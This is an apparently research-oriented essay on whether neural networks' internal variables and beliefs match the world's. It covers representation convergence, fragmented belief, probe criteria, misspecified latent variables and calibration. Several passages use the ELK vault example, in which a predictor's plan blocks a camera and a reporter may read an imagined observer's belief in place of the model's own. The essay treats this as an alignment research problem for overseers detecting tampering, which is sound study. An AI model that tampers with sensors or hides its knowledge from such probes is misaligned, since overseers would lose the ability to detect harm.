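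The arm and the camera were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from how the data sampled the arm's positions. It can't be attributed to non-Gaussian latents alone, because the policy's movements broke several assumptions at once. For example, one joint moved more slowly than the other. Still, the result casts doubt on the idea that the world's variables will emerge from any sufficiently good training run. A system that acts in the world produces this kind of goal-directed data, whereas Klindt and colleagues recommend training on something closer to random exploration.

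### Do networks converge in practice?

The most commonly cited evidence for convergence comes from comparing trained networks with each other. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they get larger and train on more data, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and text are different shadows of the same world.

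Later researchers have found the evidence much weaker than it first appeared. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the original test, which used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with one caption each. For each image, the test finds the ten other images whose representations in an image model are most similar to its own. It then finds the ten captions that a language model represents as most similar to that image's caption, and counts how many of them belong to the ten images. Koepke and colleagues measured an overlap of 13.5% for one pair of models, where chance would give about 1%. When they searched among 15 million samples instead, the overlap fell to 0.8%.

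That is still far above chance, so the models have something in common. But in a small collection, two models can have the same neighbours for an item because nothing closer is available. If only one other picture shows a car, both will match a car to it. In a large collection, the image model might match the car to others photographed from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption to captions about the same make. Both sets of matches are reasonable, but they don't overlap. When Koepke and colleagues instead set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size, agreement held steady as the collection grew. They conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. They also found that the reported tendency for stronger language models to agree more with image models levelled off among recent ones.

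The way researchers measure similarity can create an appearance of convergence. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Some similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions in a representation, even when two representations are unrelated. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, recalculated the scores each time, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. After this correction, the convergence in global structure largely disappeared. The same items still tended to be neighbours in different models, but the distances between them did not tend to match.

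Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues doubt that the agreement that survives the correction is local, and read it as another sign of the same coarse overlap. In a collection of about a thousand, the ten nearest neighbours are the nearest 1%, which may amount to little more than "other pictures of animals". The calibrated results come from small collections, so they don't settle the matter, and the drop at 15 million samples favours Koepke and colleagues.

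*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) suggests that the question of how far networks converge may have no single answer, because the training procedure and objective determine which measures of similarity two independently trained models will reliably satisfy. Preregistered tests supported the main predictions of its two theorems, but several of those predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

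These comparisons measure how similar models' representations are to each other, not whether they match the world. Two wet-street models from the first town would score as perfectly similar even though both would be wrong in the second town. Experiments with simulated orbits and board games come closer to a direct test because researchers know the true variables.

### Shared data and shared senses

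The similarity that remains might reflect regularities in human records rather than in the world itself. The networks learned from photographs, captions and web pages that people made, mostly about objects of a size that people notice. Even satellite images come from instruments that people designed and pointed at places that interested them. Many networks also have similar architectures and training methods, which could explain some of the similarity.

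Training on broader data, such as medical scans and protein structures, could plausibly reduce this problem for a wide range of ordinary subjects by bringing what the networks share closer to the world itself. But the added data will also come from human instruments and reflect human decisions about what to measure, so it may not remove a bias common to all the sources.

Translating a network's variables into human terms is easier when people and networks have learned from the same sort of world, and for that purpose it hardly matters why their variables overlap. The reason does matter when the records the networks learned from are wrong. Networks trained on old medical books that blamed disease on bad air might all develop a variable for miasma, and it might help them predict the next sentence very well. We could learn about the books from the networks' agreement, but it would be poor evidence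 about disease.

Wentworth accepts that natural abstractions, the high-level concepts he expects many kinds of mind to share, depend partly on the observer. *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent* (Soto, 2024) records a conversation in which Soto put this point to him, using gas pressure as an example. Pressure may be a natural way to summarise a gas only for those who care about its large-scale behaviour. Someone who cared about the position of one particular molecule might have no use for it.

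Wentworth replied that caring about the molecule would not change the summary. The motion of a gas is chaotic, so without extremely precise measurements, nobody can predict where the molecule will be much later any better than they could from the pressure, volume and temperature alone. He argued that observers can't choose which large-scale variables to track, because their observations determine what they can distinguish. Soto pointed out, and Wentworth agreed, that this still makes the abstractions depend on the observer, since a creature with different senses might arrive at different summaries.

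Soto then asked why this didn't worry Wentworth, who hopes to find human concepts inside an AI. An AI might develop a goal involving tiny molecular patterns, and its concepts might shift to track them. Wentworth answered that some goals reward general intelligence. In a game whose winning condition stays hidden until late, a good player gathers resources and information that would help with almost any goal, and learns to pick up new concepts as they become relevant. He expects dangerous and highly useful AI systems to have this ability, and he thinks people have it too. If so, a person could understand the molecular patterns once she paid attention to them, even if she had never needed the concept before.

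This claim is weaker than saying that all good predictors share the same variables. It allows an AI to track things that people currently don't, but requires that people can learn the concepts when they need to. Researchers would also have to notice when the AI's concepts have changed. Soto found the expectation reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it, because its practical value depends on how much different observers' abstractions overlap.

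## The view that there may be no single set of beliefs to recover

Both previous positions assume that a network contains a set of variables that someone could translate into ours, but training does not guarantee this. Training scores a language model on one piece of text at a time, so the model might do well by using one computation for geography questions, another for directions and a third for imitating people who get lost. It would still have a single distribution Q over text, since it assigns a probability to every possible next word. But if its computations imply different things about where a street goes, it has no single distribution over the world that the text describes.

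Researchers have begun to use simulated worlds to study how often networks work like this. Philosophers had already asked what someone believes when the parts of their mind disagree.

### Fragmented beliefs

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), David Lewis says he used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the first two beliefs put the street and the railway at least 50 degrees apart, which contradicts the third. Lewis didn't notice the contradiction because his beliefs were split into fragments that he used in different situations. One fragment had the street running east–west, another had the railway running north–south, and both had the two running parallel. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran northeast–southwest.

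Lewis counts something as true according to his beliefs if it is true according to any one fragment. By this rule, he believed that the street ran east–west and believed that the railway ran north–south, but he did not believe the conjunction. A researcher who read each belief correctly and then joined them would attribute to him a view he never held.

Robert Stalnaker argued in 1984 that each of a person's actions can be rational and guided by a coherent picture of the world, even if no single picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, turn this idea into a decision theory. They represent a state of mind by an "access table", which lists kinds of situation and gives a separate probability distribution for each. In situation c, the agent should choose whatever maximises expected utility according to that situation's distribution, P_c. An agent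 whose table has only one row is the ordinary coherent agent of the earlier sections.

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) give the example of a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but, when working with a sketch artist, just as confidently describes a fat man with no beard. If we said she was unsure about the beard, we would wrongly predict that she hesitates. If we said she believed both that the man had a beard and that he didn't, the same description would fit a second witness who picks out beardless men and describes bearded ones. To predict what either witness will do, we have to say which belief goes with which task.

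There is also a logical reason for using several distributions instead of one that is slightly incoherent. A competent thinker shouldn't give a statement a higher probability than something that obviously follows from it. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, which obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. If q is the thinker's single set of probabilities, then

q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so q(A₁) ≤ q(Aₙ), even if the whole chain is a proof that would take hours to find. Anyone who got every easy step right in this way would also get every hard proof right. Elga and Rayo avoid this result by letting different information become available as the thinker's attention moves.

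An access table doesn't describe the mechanism behind the behaviour, and its rows need not correspond to separate parts of a mind. A network might store a fact once but be able to use it only for some purposes, just as a telephone directory sorted by name contains everyone's number but is little use for finding out who has a certain number. A probe could then find the fact in a situation where the network couldn't act on it.

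With enough rows, such a table could fit almost any behaviour without explaining it. Elga and Rayo therefore want the rows to be as broad as possible while still accounting for what the person does. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds models of this kind promising but still a crude simplification.

Some recent evidence suggests that language models don't make up unrelated beliefs each time they think. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models cases with an unknown fact, such as whether a certain player was the Werewolf. They had each model reason about the same case several times from scratch, then asked for a numerical probability after each line of reasoning. The answers that followed one line of reasoning typically helped predict those that followed another. This doesn't rule out fragments like the witness's, though, because her beliefs changed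 when the task did, and here the task stayed the same.

### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a language model might track the truth piecemeal. They propose four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires that what researchers decode from the representation be mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and true beliefs do that best. But accuracy on one dataset is not enough. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that identified true sentences with high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the sentences contained no negations. When they tested the probes on negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on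 common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

Those probes failed on coherence, which in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense also requires beliefs to stay the same when a claim is reworded. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe equally strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. Otherwise it would be hard to say what the model believes. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities a model assigns to the two should add up to one. But many things other than beliefs are coherent. A complete description of an imaginary world would pass every test of consistency and still be inaccurate.

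Uniformity requires that one decoding method work across different subjects. This is mainly a practical requirement, since researchers want to train a probe on questions they can answer and use it on questions they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence against uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements in a network's activations could differ between positive and negative statements about cities. A network might represent both kinds of statement accurately, and use both representations, without meeting this requirement. Better tools could change that verdict. For example, if the truth of complicated sentences always appears in later layers than the truth of simple ones, a decoding method that allows for this would count as uniform.

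Finally, use requires the model to rely on the representation, as one relies on a belief, when deciding what to output. Beliefs are supposed to guide action, and a representation could be accurate, coherent and uniform without affecting what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, this is evidence that the model was using the representation.

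A fragmented network could do well on accuracy and use, and be coherent within each fragment, but fail on uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein would then grant that it has beliefs in some sense, but not that it has a single belief-like representation.

### Charity and false beliefs

If accuracy helps to identify a belief, it is unclear how to identify a false one. Herrmann and Levinstein propose to find true beliefs first and extend the method to false ones later. They compare this with the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson applied to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. We must first assume that most of what she believes is true, because otherwise we cannot connect her words with the world. If she says a certain word whenever it rains, we conclude that it means "rain". We need to know this before we can recognize that she is mistaken when she says it on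 a dry day. The assumption covers obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, but not monetary policy or quantum computing.

Charity works well where the model is mostly right, but it can mislead researchers elsewhere. Suppose the wet-street model also receives humidity readings and computes from them a variable that correctly indicates whether it rained on 90% of days in either town. The model does not use this variable when deciding whether to water the garden, and relies on its usual inference from the wet street. In the first town, guessing "rain" whenever the street is wet is right on 98.6% of days, so a search for the most accurate variable would find the one the model acts on. In the sprinkler town, the same guess is right on only 65% of days, so the search would choose the humidity variable, even though it is a worse guide to what the model will do.

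When several readings of a network are possible, the principle of charity favours the one that makes the network right, which draws a reader towards the world's variables. That reading is wrong when the network is mistaken. The use criterion corrects the error here, because changing the humidity variable would not affect the watering.

Lewis had a different version of charity, in which an interpreter should attribute the errors she would have made herself with the same evidence and training. Someone who had lived only in the first town would also take a wet street in the second as a sign of rain, so this version correctly gives 0.96. It amounts to asking what a model could reasonably believe after its training, a test that Herrmann and Levinstein set aside as impractical.

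In practice, an interpreter can't compare a model's beliefs directly with the world. Abram Demski's *ELK Thought Dump* (2022) imagines Alice trying to judge which of Bob's beliefs are true. She can only compare them with her own, so any mistake they share will look true to her. Researchers try to avoid this by testing probes on settled facts. But Herrmann and Levinstein point out that, on settled facts, the true statements are also the ones that scientists accept and that are easy to verify online. A probe might have detected any of these three properties, and a statement can have one without the others on the disputed questions where we would most like to know what the model thinks.

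### Representations that aren't beliefs

A researcher could also decode a representation perfectly and be wrong to call it the model's belief. To predict what a thief will do, the predictor in the diamond vault example may need to represent what the thief thinks is happening. It might also represent what a guard thinks and what other people watching the cameras would conclude. If one of these imagined observers is usually right, that observer's opinions will match the predictor's own in most of the training data, and a reporter could learn to read the observer's opinions instead of the predictor's.

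Testing whether the predictor uses a representation is not enough to show whose belief it encodes. Suppose the thief thinks the alarm is off, but the predictor represents it as on. If researchers change the predictor's representation of the thief's belief to "on", the predictor will forecast that he stays away, which shows that it uses this representation. To find the predictor's own belief, they have to look at how the forecast changes. Changing that belief to "off" should produce a forecast in which the thief walks in and no alarm sounds.

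The predictor's opinion might also combine estimates from several internal parts. A reporter that learned to read only the part that usually prevails would do well until the other parts outweighed it.

Other beliefs may not be stored explicitly anywhere in the network. If a ship's log records forty barrels on Monday and thirty on Friday, we can infer that ten are gone, even if no entry states this. A reporter would have to draw similar inferences to give a full account of what a network believes. But a reporter that understood only parts of the network could invent plausible beliefs to connect them. We can usually tell a fair inference from an invention when we understand the source, and nobody yet understands large networks that well. Both problems would remain even if developers could train a reporter to try to translate the predictor rather than imitate a human.

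### When a model ought to be coherent

Under Herrmann and Levinstein's second criterion, incoherence is a sign that researchers have not found a belief. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that some models have no reason to be coherent. They distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she falls short of a standard that applies to her. That standard doesn't apply to a toaster, so a toaster is arational.

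Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that a false belief is defective simply because it is false. Other representations can be false without being defective, as when you imagine that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict text. A model with no further training has the job of matching that text, and a simple but inaccurate picture of the world might do this job very well. The text also contradicts itself, so a model that reproduces the contradictions is doing what it should. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such models generally have no beliefs and are arational.

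Developers can change this by further training a model to answer truthfully, connecting it to the world through a camera, or choosing true text for it to learn from. Its internal representations may then have the function of being true, which makes contradictions among them failures. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a weakness here, because human raters reward what they believe to be true.

For degrees of belief, they rely on a theorem that James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.96 and no rain a probability of 0.4. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between these probabilities and the truth values, which are 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. A coherent model that gives 0.78 and 0.22 scores lower whether or not it rains.

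| | Score if it rained | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 and 0.4 | 0.16 | 1.28 |
| 0.78 and 0.22 | 0.10 | 1.22 |

Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however the world turns out, so a model meant to be accurate ought to have coherent probabilities.

To apply this to a language model, Hofweber and colleagues need to know how strongly it believes something. They ask it a yes-or-no question and divide the probability of an affirmative answer by the total probability of affirmative and negative answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6, "no" has 0.2 and evasive replies make up the rest, the model's degree of belief is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. They call this "revealed" belief and accept that it won't work for a model that can lie, so it can't distinguish a lie from a mistake.

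Herrmann and Levinstein would resist the conclusion about pre-trained models. They argue that a system's training objective doesn't determine how it meets that objective. Evolution selected people for reproducing, and people came to track the truth as a by-product. Hofweber and colleagues could agree that a pre-trained model tracks the truth and still deny that it has beliefs, because its representations could serve their function equally well if they were false. This disagreement matters little for predicting behaviour, because the wet-street model's 0.96 explains why it skips watering, whatever the function of that number.

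The disagreement matters more when researchers find a contradiction. In a pre-trained model, a contradictory reading may be accurate because the model has learned contradictory text, so discarding it as a failed measurement would be a mistake. Hofweber and colleagues point out that in a model with further training, it is hard to know whether a contradiction is a failure of rationality or something the model faithfully learned. They suggest training models from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction.

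### Do safety questions need a whole set of beliefs?

Someone who wants to recover a model's own variables can accept much of this and reply that safety often depends on narrow questions. *ELK Thought Dump* quotes John Wentworth, who set aside the problem of answering arbitrary questions in ordinary language and asked only whether there is a screen in front of the vault's camera. He expected methods for detecting the screen to extend to other plans that tamper with sensors. A predictor might represent the camera clearly even if its views about economics are inconsistent. In an access table, researchers would need only the row that guides the plan.

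They would have to make sure it was the right row. Someone who had studied only the witness's choices in line-ups would have predicted the wrong sketch. Similarly, if a network uses one computation to choose a plan and another to answer questions about it, researchers need to read the one that chooses the plan. They also can't rely on uniformity, so a probe trained on the kinds of tampering people already recognise might not work on a new kind, which is the kind they most need to detect.

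Even a narrow question can depend on several beliefs. Suppose one part of a network represents that a panel will come down at noon, and another represents that the camera looks through the place where the panel will be. If the network never puts these together, then by Lewis's rule it doesn't believe that the plan will block the camera, so an honest reporter would not warn anyone. Researchers could combine the two beliefs themselves, but only if they already knew which ones to look for. A predictor that correctly forecasts the blocked view would probably have to combine them, so the reply is more convincing for tampering that affects the forecast footage. It is weaker for harm that no camera records, because predicting the footage may never have required working out that the harm would happen.

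## What a model learns when no version of it is correct

Data from the sprinkler town would correct the wet-street model, but more data would not help the version that treats each day as unrelated to the last. That version would still predict a 26% chance of a wet street on dry days in either town, however long it trained on records from both. Whether more data closes the gap between a model's variables and the world's therefore depends on what the model can express.

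### The closest fit

Each setting of a model's parameters gives one distribution, and together these distributions form a class. Training compares members of the class by how much probability they give to the data. For a member Q, the average log probability per observation approaches Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) as data accumulate, and

Σ P(x) log₂ Q(x) = Σ P(x) log₂ P(x) − D(P‖Q).

The first term on the right is the same for every member, so the member with the smallest KL divergence from P wins in the long run. If one member is closer than another by just 0.01 bits per observation, its likelihood will be higher by a factor of about 2¹⁰, or a thousand, after 1,000 observations. The winning member may still be far from P, since it only has to be closer than the others.

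Statisticians have worked out when this informal argument holds. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions a Bayesian learner's probability concentrates on a set of parameter values, but the set may contain several values and the learner may never settle on one of them. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, studied learners that pick the parameters under which the data are most probable. Their estimates converge to a limit, which may or may not be correct for the parameters someone cares about. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the Bayesian result to much more flexible models. They proved that the posterior concentrates around the member of the model class closest to P in KL divergence if the observations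 are independent, the prior gives enough probability to the neighbourhood of that member, and the class is not too complex.

Statisticians call the parameters of this closest member "pseudo-true". Zafar and Nicholls (2024) note in *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* that a pseudo-true value can still be informative if the parameter has a physical meaning, but in other cases it has no meaningful interpretation. The two-town model has both kinds, since its 30% for rain is correct in both towns and its 26% for wet streets on dry days is correct in neither. Kleijn and van der Vaart give a more useful example of a harmless error, in which someone fitting a curve to data wrongly assumes that the noise follows a bell curve but can still recover the right curve.

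### An invented cause

A model can also match the observables perfectly and have a latent variable that corresponds to nothing. Suppose the world tosses a fair coin to produce one bit, then copies it to a second bit, making a mistake one time in ten. The model's designer has assumed that neither bit influences the other and that both are noisy readings of a hidden cause, which is also a fair coin. If each bit matches the cause with probability a, the bits agree when both match it or both fail to, so the model needs

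a² + (1 − a)² = 0.9,

which gives a ≈ 0.947. With that value, it reproduces the frequencies of all four pairs of bits exactly.

| | World | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the bits agree | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the second bit is 1, after seeing that the first is 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the second bit is 1, after someone sets the first to 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The model is calibrated, and its KL divergence from P is zero, so no amount of observing the bits would provide evidence against it. Its predictions are wrong only when someone intervenes. In the model, changing a reading does not change the cause, so it predicts that setting the first bit will leave the second unchanged.

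When the first bit is 1, the model gives a probability of 0.947 that the hidden cause is 1. Unlike the model's belief about rain, this belief can't be compared with an ideal posterior or the actual state of the world, because the world contains no hidden cause. The cause is also not a natural latent, since neither bit determines it. But someone predicting the model's behaviour would still need to know about this variable. For example, if the model's goal were to make the second bit 1, it would predict that setting the first bit wouldn't help.

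The data do not even determine which cause the model invents. If the two bits can match the hidden cause with different probabilities, a and b, any pair with (2a − 1)(2b − 1) = 0.8 fits the data perfectly. One trained model might use 0.947 for both, while another uses 1 and 0.9, which makes its hidden cause identical to the first bit. Both models would make the same predictions about the observed bits.

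Experiments would expose the error. If someone repeatedly set the first bit, the model would still give the second bit even odds and would lose about 0.53 bits per trial compared with the true process. But training on those experiments would not fix the model, because no setting of its parameters lets one bit affect the other. It would need a different structure as well as different data.

### Four bits in a chain

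If the second bit is copied to a third and the third to a fourth, with the same error rate, a single two-valued hidden cause can still reproduce the first three bits by matching the second exactly, but it can't reproduce all four.

To see why, we can score each bit as +1 or −1. The average product of two bits then measures how strongly they are related. It is 0.8 for neighbours, 0.64 for bits two places apart and 0.512 for the two ends. If a two-valued cause explained all these relationships, each bit would have one number measuring how strongly it depends on the cause, and the average product for any pair would be their two numbers multiplied together. The average for bits 1 and 2 times the average for bits 3 and 4 would then equal the average for bits 1 and 3 times the average for bits 2 and 4, because both multiply the same four numbers. In the chain, the results are 0.64 and about 0.41.

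So the model can only approximate the chain. If the hidden cause is a fair coin, the closest fit has the four bits matching it with probabilities of about 0.90, 0.98, 0.92 and 0.84, which makes the cause almost a copy of the second bit. But the chain has the same statistics backwards, so the same probabilities in reverse order fit equally well, with a cause that is almost a copy of the third bit. Berk allowed for this kind of tie, where more than one parameter setting fits best. Chance variations in the data determine which of the two a Bayesian learner favours, and it can keep switching between them however much data it sees.

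This time the error shows in the predictions. The closest fit is about 0.20 bits per sequence away from P. The version that follows the second bit gives the last two bits a 78% chance of agreeing, but they agree 90% of the time.

A more flexible model can remove the visible error without learning the world's structure. Modern neural networks are far more flexible than a model with one two-valued variable, and flexibility does help with prediction. A hidden cause with four possible values, for example, could record both middle bits and reproduce the chain exactly. But it would still be a common cause, so the model would still predict that setting the first bit changes nothing.

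### A learner that misses the closest fit

Learning doesn't always find even the best available approximation. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows this in an experiment where about half the data points scatter around a flat line and the other half lie exactly on it, all at the same spot. The learner can choose a flat line or a more complicated curve, but it must assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. Of the models available to the learner, the flat line with moderate noise is the closest fit and gives the best predictions by squared error.

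A standard Bayesian learner given 100 points overfits, with curves that wiggle through the scattered data, even though the noiseless points should make the problem easier. In a larger experiment, where only four of the available input variables mattered, the learner spread its probability over models with many irrelevant variables. It recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data when Grünwald and van Ommen gave it up to 100 inputs instead of 50. They infer that it might never recover if the number of inputs were unlimited, though they have not proved this for ordinary regression. The same learner did very well when the model's assumption about noise was correct.

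A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over all the models in its class that it still considers plausible, and this average need not belong to the class. If many wiggly curves all pass close to the noiseless spot but differ elsewhere, their averaged prediction can be narrow at that spot and wide elsewhere. No single curve with constant noise can produce this pattern. The average does better than the closest single model on log loss, the penalty that training a predictor usually minimises. The learner therefore keeps giving weight to the bad curves, so its predictions are better by the training measure but its variables are further from the world's.

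Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, counts each observation as a fraction of one and chooses the fraction from the data. It did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct and far better when the model was wrong. They describe their data as "evilly chosen" and leave open how often real data behave like this. They consider standard Bayes perfectly good for anyone who cares only about log loss.

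*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (Labarthe, 2026) has since applied a version of SafeBayes to networks such as friendships in a karate club. The models give each member of the network a position in an imaginary space and make links less likely as distance increases. Real networks often can't fit into such a space. For example, a popular person may have so many friends who don't know each other that there isn't room to place them all near that person but far from one another. On all six real networks tested, the method gave each observation a weight below one. However, the artificial networks in the study also violated the models' assumptions, so they can't show how often the method would do this with a correct model.

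### Classes in a single population

Psychologists have argued for two decades about invented latent variables in their data. They use growth mixture models to sort people into classes by how a measurement, such as a pupil's mathematics score, changes over time. Each class usually has a bell-shaped distribution. In 2003, Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran showed that if the data come from a single population with a skewed distribution, these models tend to find two or more classes. One bell curve can't reproduce the skew, but a large one overlapping a smaller one to the side comes closer.

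Larger samples make this worse. Suppose a model with two classes is closer to P than a model with one by 0.02 bits per pupil. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for choosing the number of classes, adds a penalty of ½ log₂ n bits for each extra parameter, where n is the number of pupils. In the simplest case, a second class adds three parameters, for its average, spread and share of the population.

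| Pupils | Evidence for a second class (bits) | Charge for a second class (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 20 |

With 100 pupils, the rule correctly selects one population, but with 10,000 it selects two by a very wide margin. Two bell curves do describe the scores better than one, so the rule is working as it should. The mistake is to conclude that there are two kinds of pupil. *Extracting Spurious Latent Classes in Growth Mixture Modeling With Nonnormal Errors* traces this mistake to researchers using the same models and measures of fit both to identify real subgroups and to approximate oddly shaped distributions.

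*Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*, Muthén's reply to Bauer and Curran, discusses newer statistical tests and recommends checking classes against other facts about the people in them, such as whether poor development in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 predicts dropping out of high school. Such a check can show that a class carries real information. It is weaker evidence that the class is a separate group, since a label for the bottom tenth of a continuous scale would also predict who drops out. *Observations on the Use of Growth Mixture Models in Psychological Research* (2008) argues that in many applications there are probably no distinct groups, and that the classes approximate continuous differences between people.

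If a school used such a model to decide who gets extra teaching, knowing the invented classes would help a great deal in predicting its decisions. Two pupils with nearly identical records might be treated differently because a boundary that exists only in the model falls between them.

### What good calibration leaves open

Calibration only compares a model's predictions with outcomes, so it can't check the model's latent variables. The common-cause model for two bits passes a calibration test because its predictions match the outcomes.

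Language models can be calibrated for much the same reason. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ask a model the same question many times, group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. It could lower its training loss by giving its most common answer slightly less probability on those questions. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training on text should produce such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed, even if it can't predict which answer is correct.

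Researchers have proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind is left to make. They assume that training finds these improvements, and they support this assumption with partial proofs and experiments. The argument doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its answers, so a model with invented latent variables could be calibrated as easily as one whose latent variables match the world's.

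The experiments covered models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. This fits the explanation, because a model may not be able to predict its answer before it has done the reasoning. Models with post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, were not reliably calibrated in any style of answer.

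### What bad calibration leaves open

A model can become poorly calibrated after post-training even if its beliefs have not got worse, because post-training may have changed how it turns them into stated probabilities. Suppose a model's internal variables support odds of 3 to 1 for an answer, a probability of 0.75, but post-training has doubled the scores it uses to compute its output. Doubling the scores squares the odds, so the model outputs odds of 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9.

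Engineers can reverse this with temperature scaling, which *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They divide every score by the same number T before converting the scores to probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

In the example, setting T to 2 restores 0.75. This doesn't change the ranking of the answers or anything earlier in the network.

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared base and post-trained versions of three small open models from 2024. They sorted answers by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, this gap was 17 percentage points on a set of trivia questions. Temperature scaling, fitted to answers that graders had marked right or wrong, reduced it to about 2 points. Having the base model assign probabilities to the post-trained model's answers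 reduced it to 3. A linear map that converted the post-trained model's final-layer activations into the base model's came within a point of that result. Post-training had evidently not destroyed the information needed for much better-calibrated confidence, since the map could recover it from those activations.

However, the base model was not a good guide on questions from another dataset, SQuAD, where its probabilities still left a gap of 30 points, compared with 9 for temperature scaling. Researchers also need access to a base model to make this comparison, so they can't make it for many of the leading commercial systems.

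Work on the confidence models state in words supports the same conclusion. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that after training for calibration, a model stated low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. Its analysis of activations suggests that the pretrained model already had the relevant signal and the training improved how late layers translated it into words.

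But uniformly exaggerated scores may not explain everything. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. Dividing every score by the same number would generally shrink that difference without removing it. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) also found that rewording a question affected the chat version of Llama 2 more than its base model. This is weaker evidence, because exaggerating the scores can itself magnify the effect of rewording. If two wordings gave a base model probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5, doubling the scores would change those probabilities to 0.9 and 0.5.

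Some of the overconfidence comes from what developers reward. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes earlier findings that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often give confident answers higher scores whether or not they are correct. A model trained this way may state a high probability because doing so earned a reward, so its stated confidence is poor evidence of what it would bet on.

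Adjusting a model's stated confidence can make it well calibrated without improving anything else. *BAS* (2026) used isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with one that fits the accuracy observed on a set of test questions, without reversing the order of any two. On a set of short factual questions, this reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy from typically 60 to 90 points to a few points. A model that is right 10% of the time could be just as well calibrated by assigning 10% confidence to every answer.

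Such a correction can also hide a sign that the model is misspecified. In the four-bit chain, the closest fit gives a probability of 0.78 that the last bit will match the third, and the gap between this and the true 0.9 shows that something is wrong. Rescaling the output to 0.9 would make that prediction perfectly calibrated, but the model would still include a hidden cause that doesn't exist, and anyone who checked only that prediction would no longer have a reason to look for it.

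## How limited computation changes the variables a model carries

The hidden-cause model got the chain of four bits wrong because none of its parameter settings was right. A predictor that could express the right answer can also go wrong if it lacks the computation to work it out and has to use a method that requires less.

The substitute might be a coarser copy of the world's variables, such as a probability of rain rounded to the nearest tenth. A researcher who looked for the world's variables would then still find approximations of them. But the predictor might instead carry different variables that do the same job. In that case, a probe for the world's variables could fail, or find something the model doesn't use.

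### Structure and randomness for a limited observer

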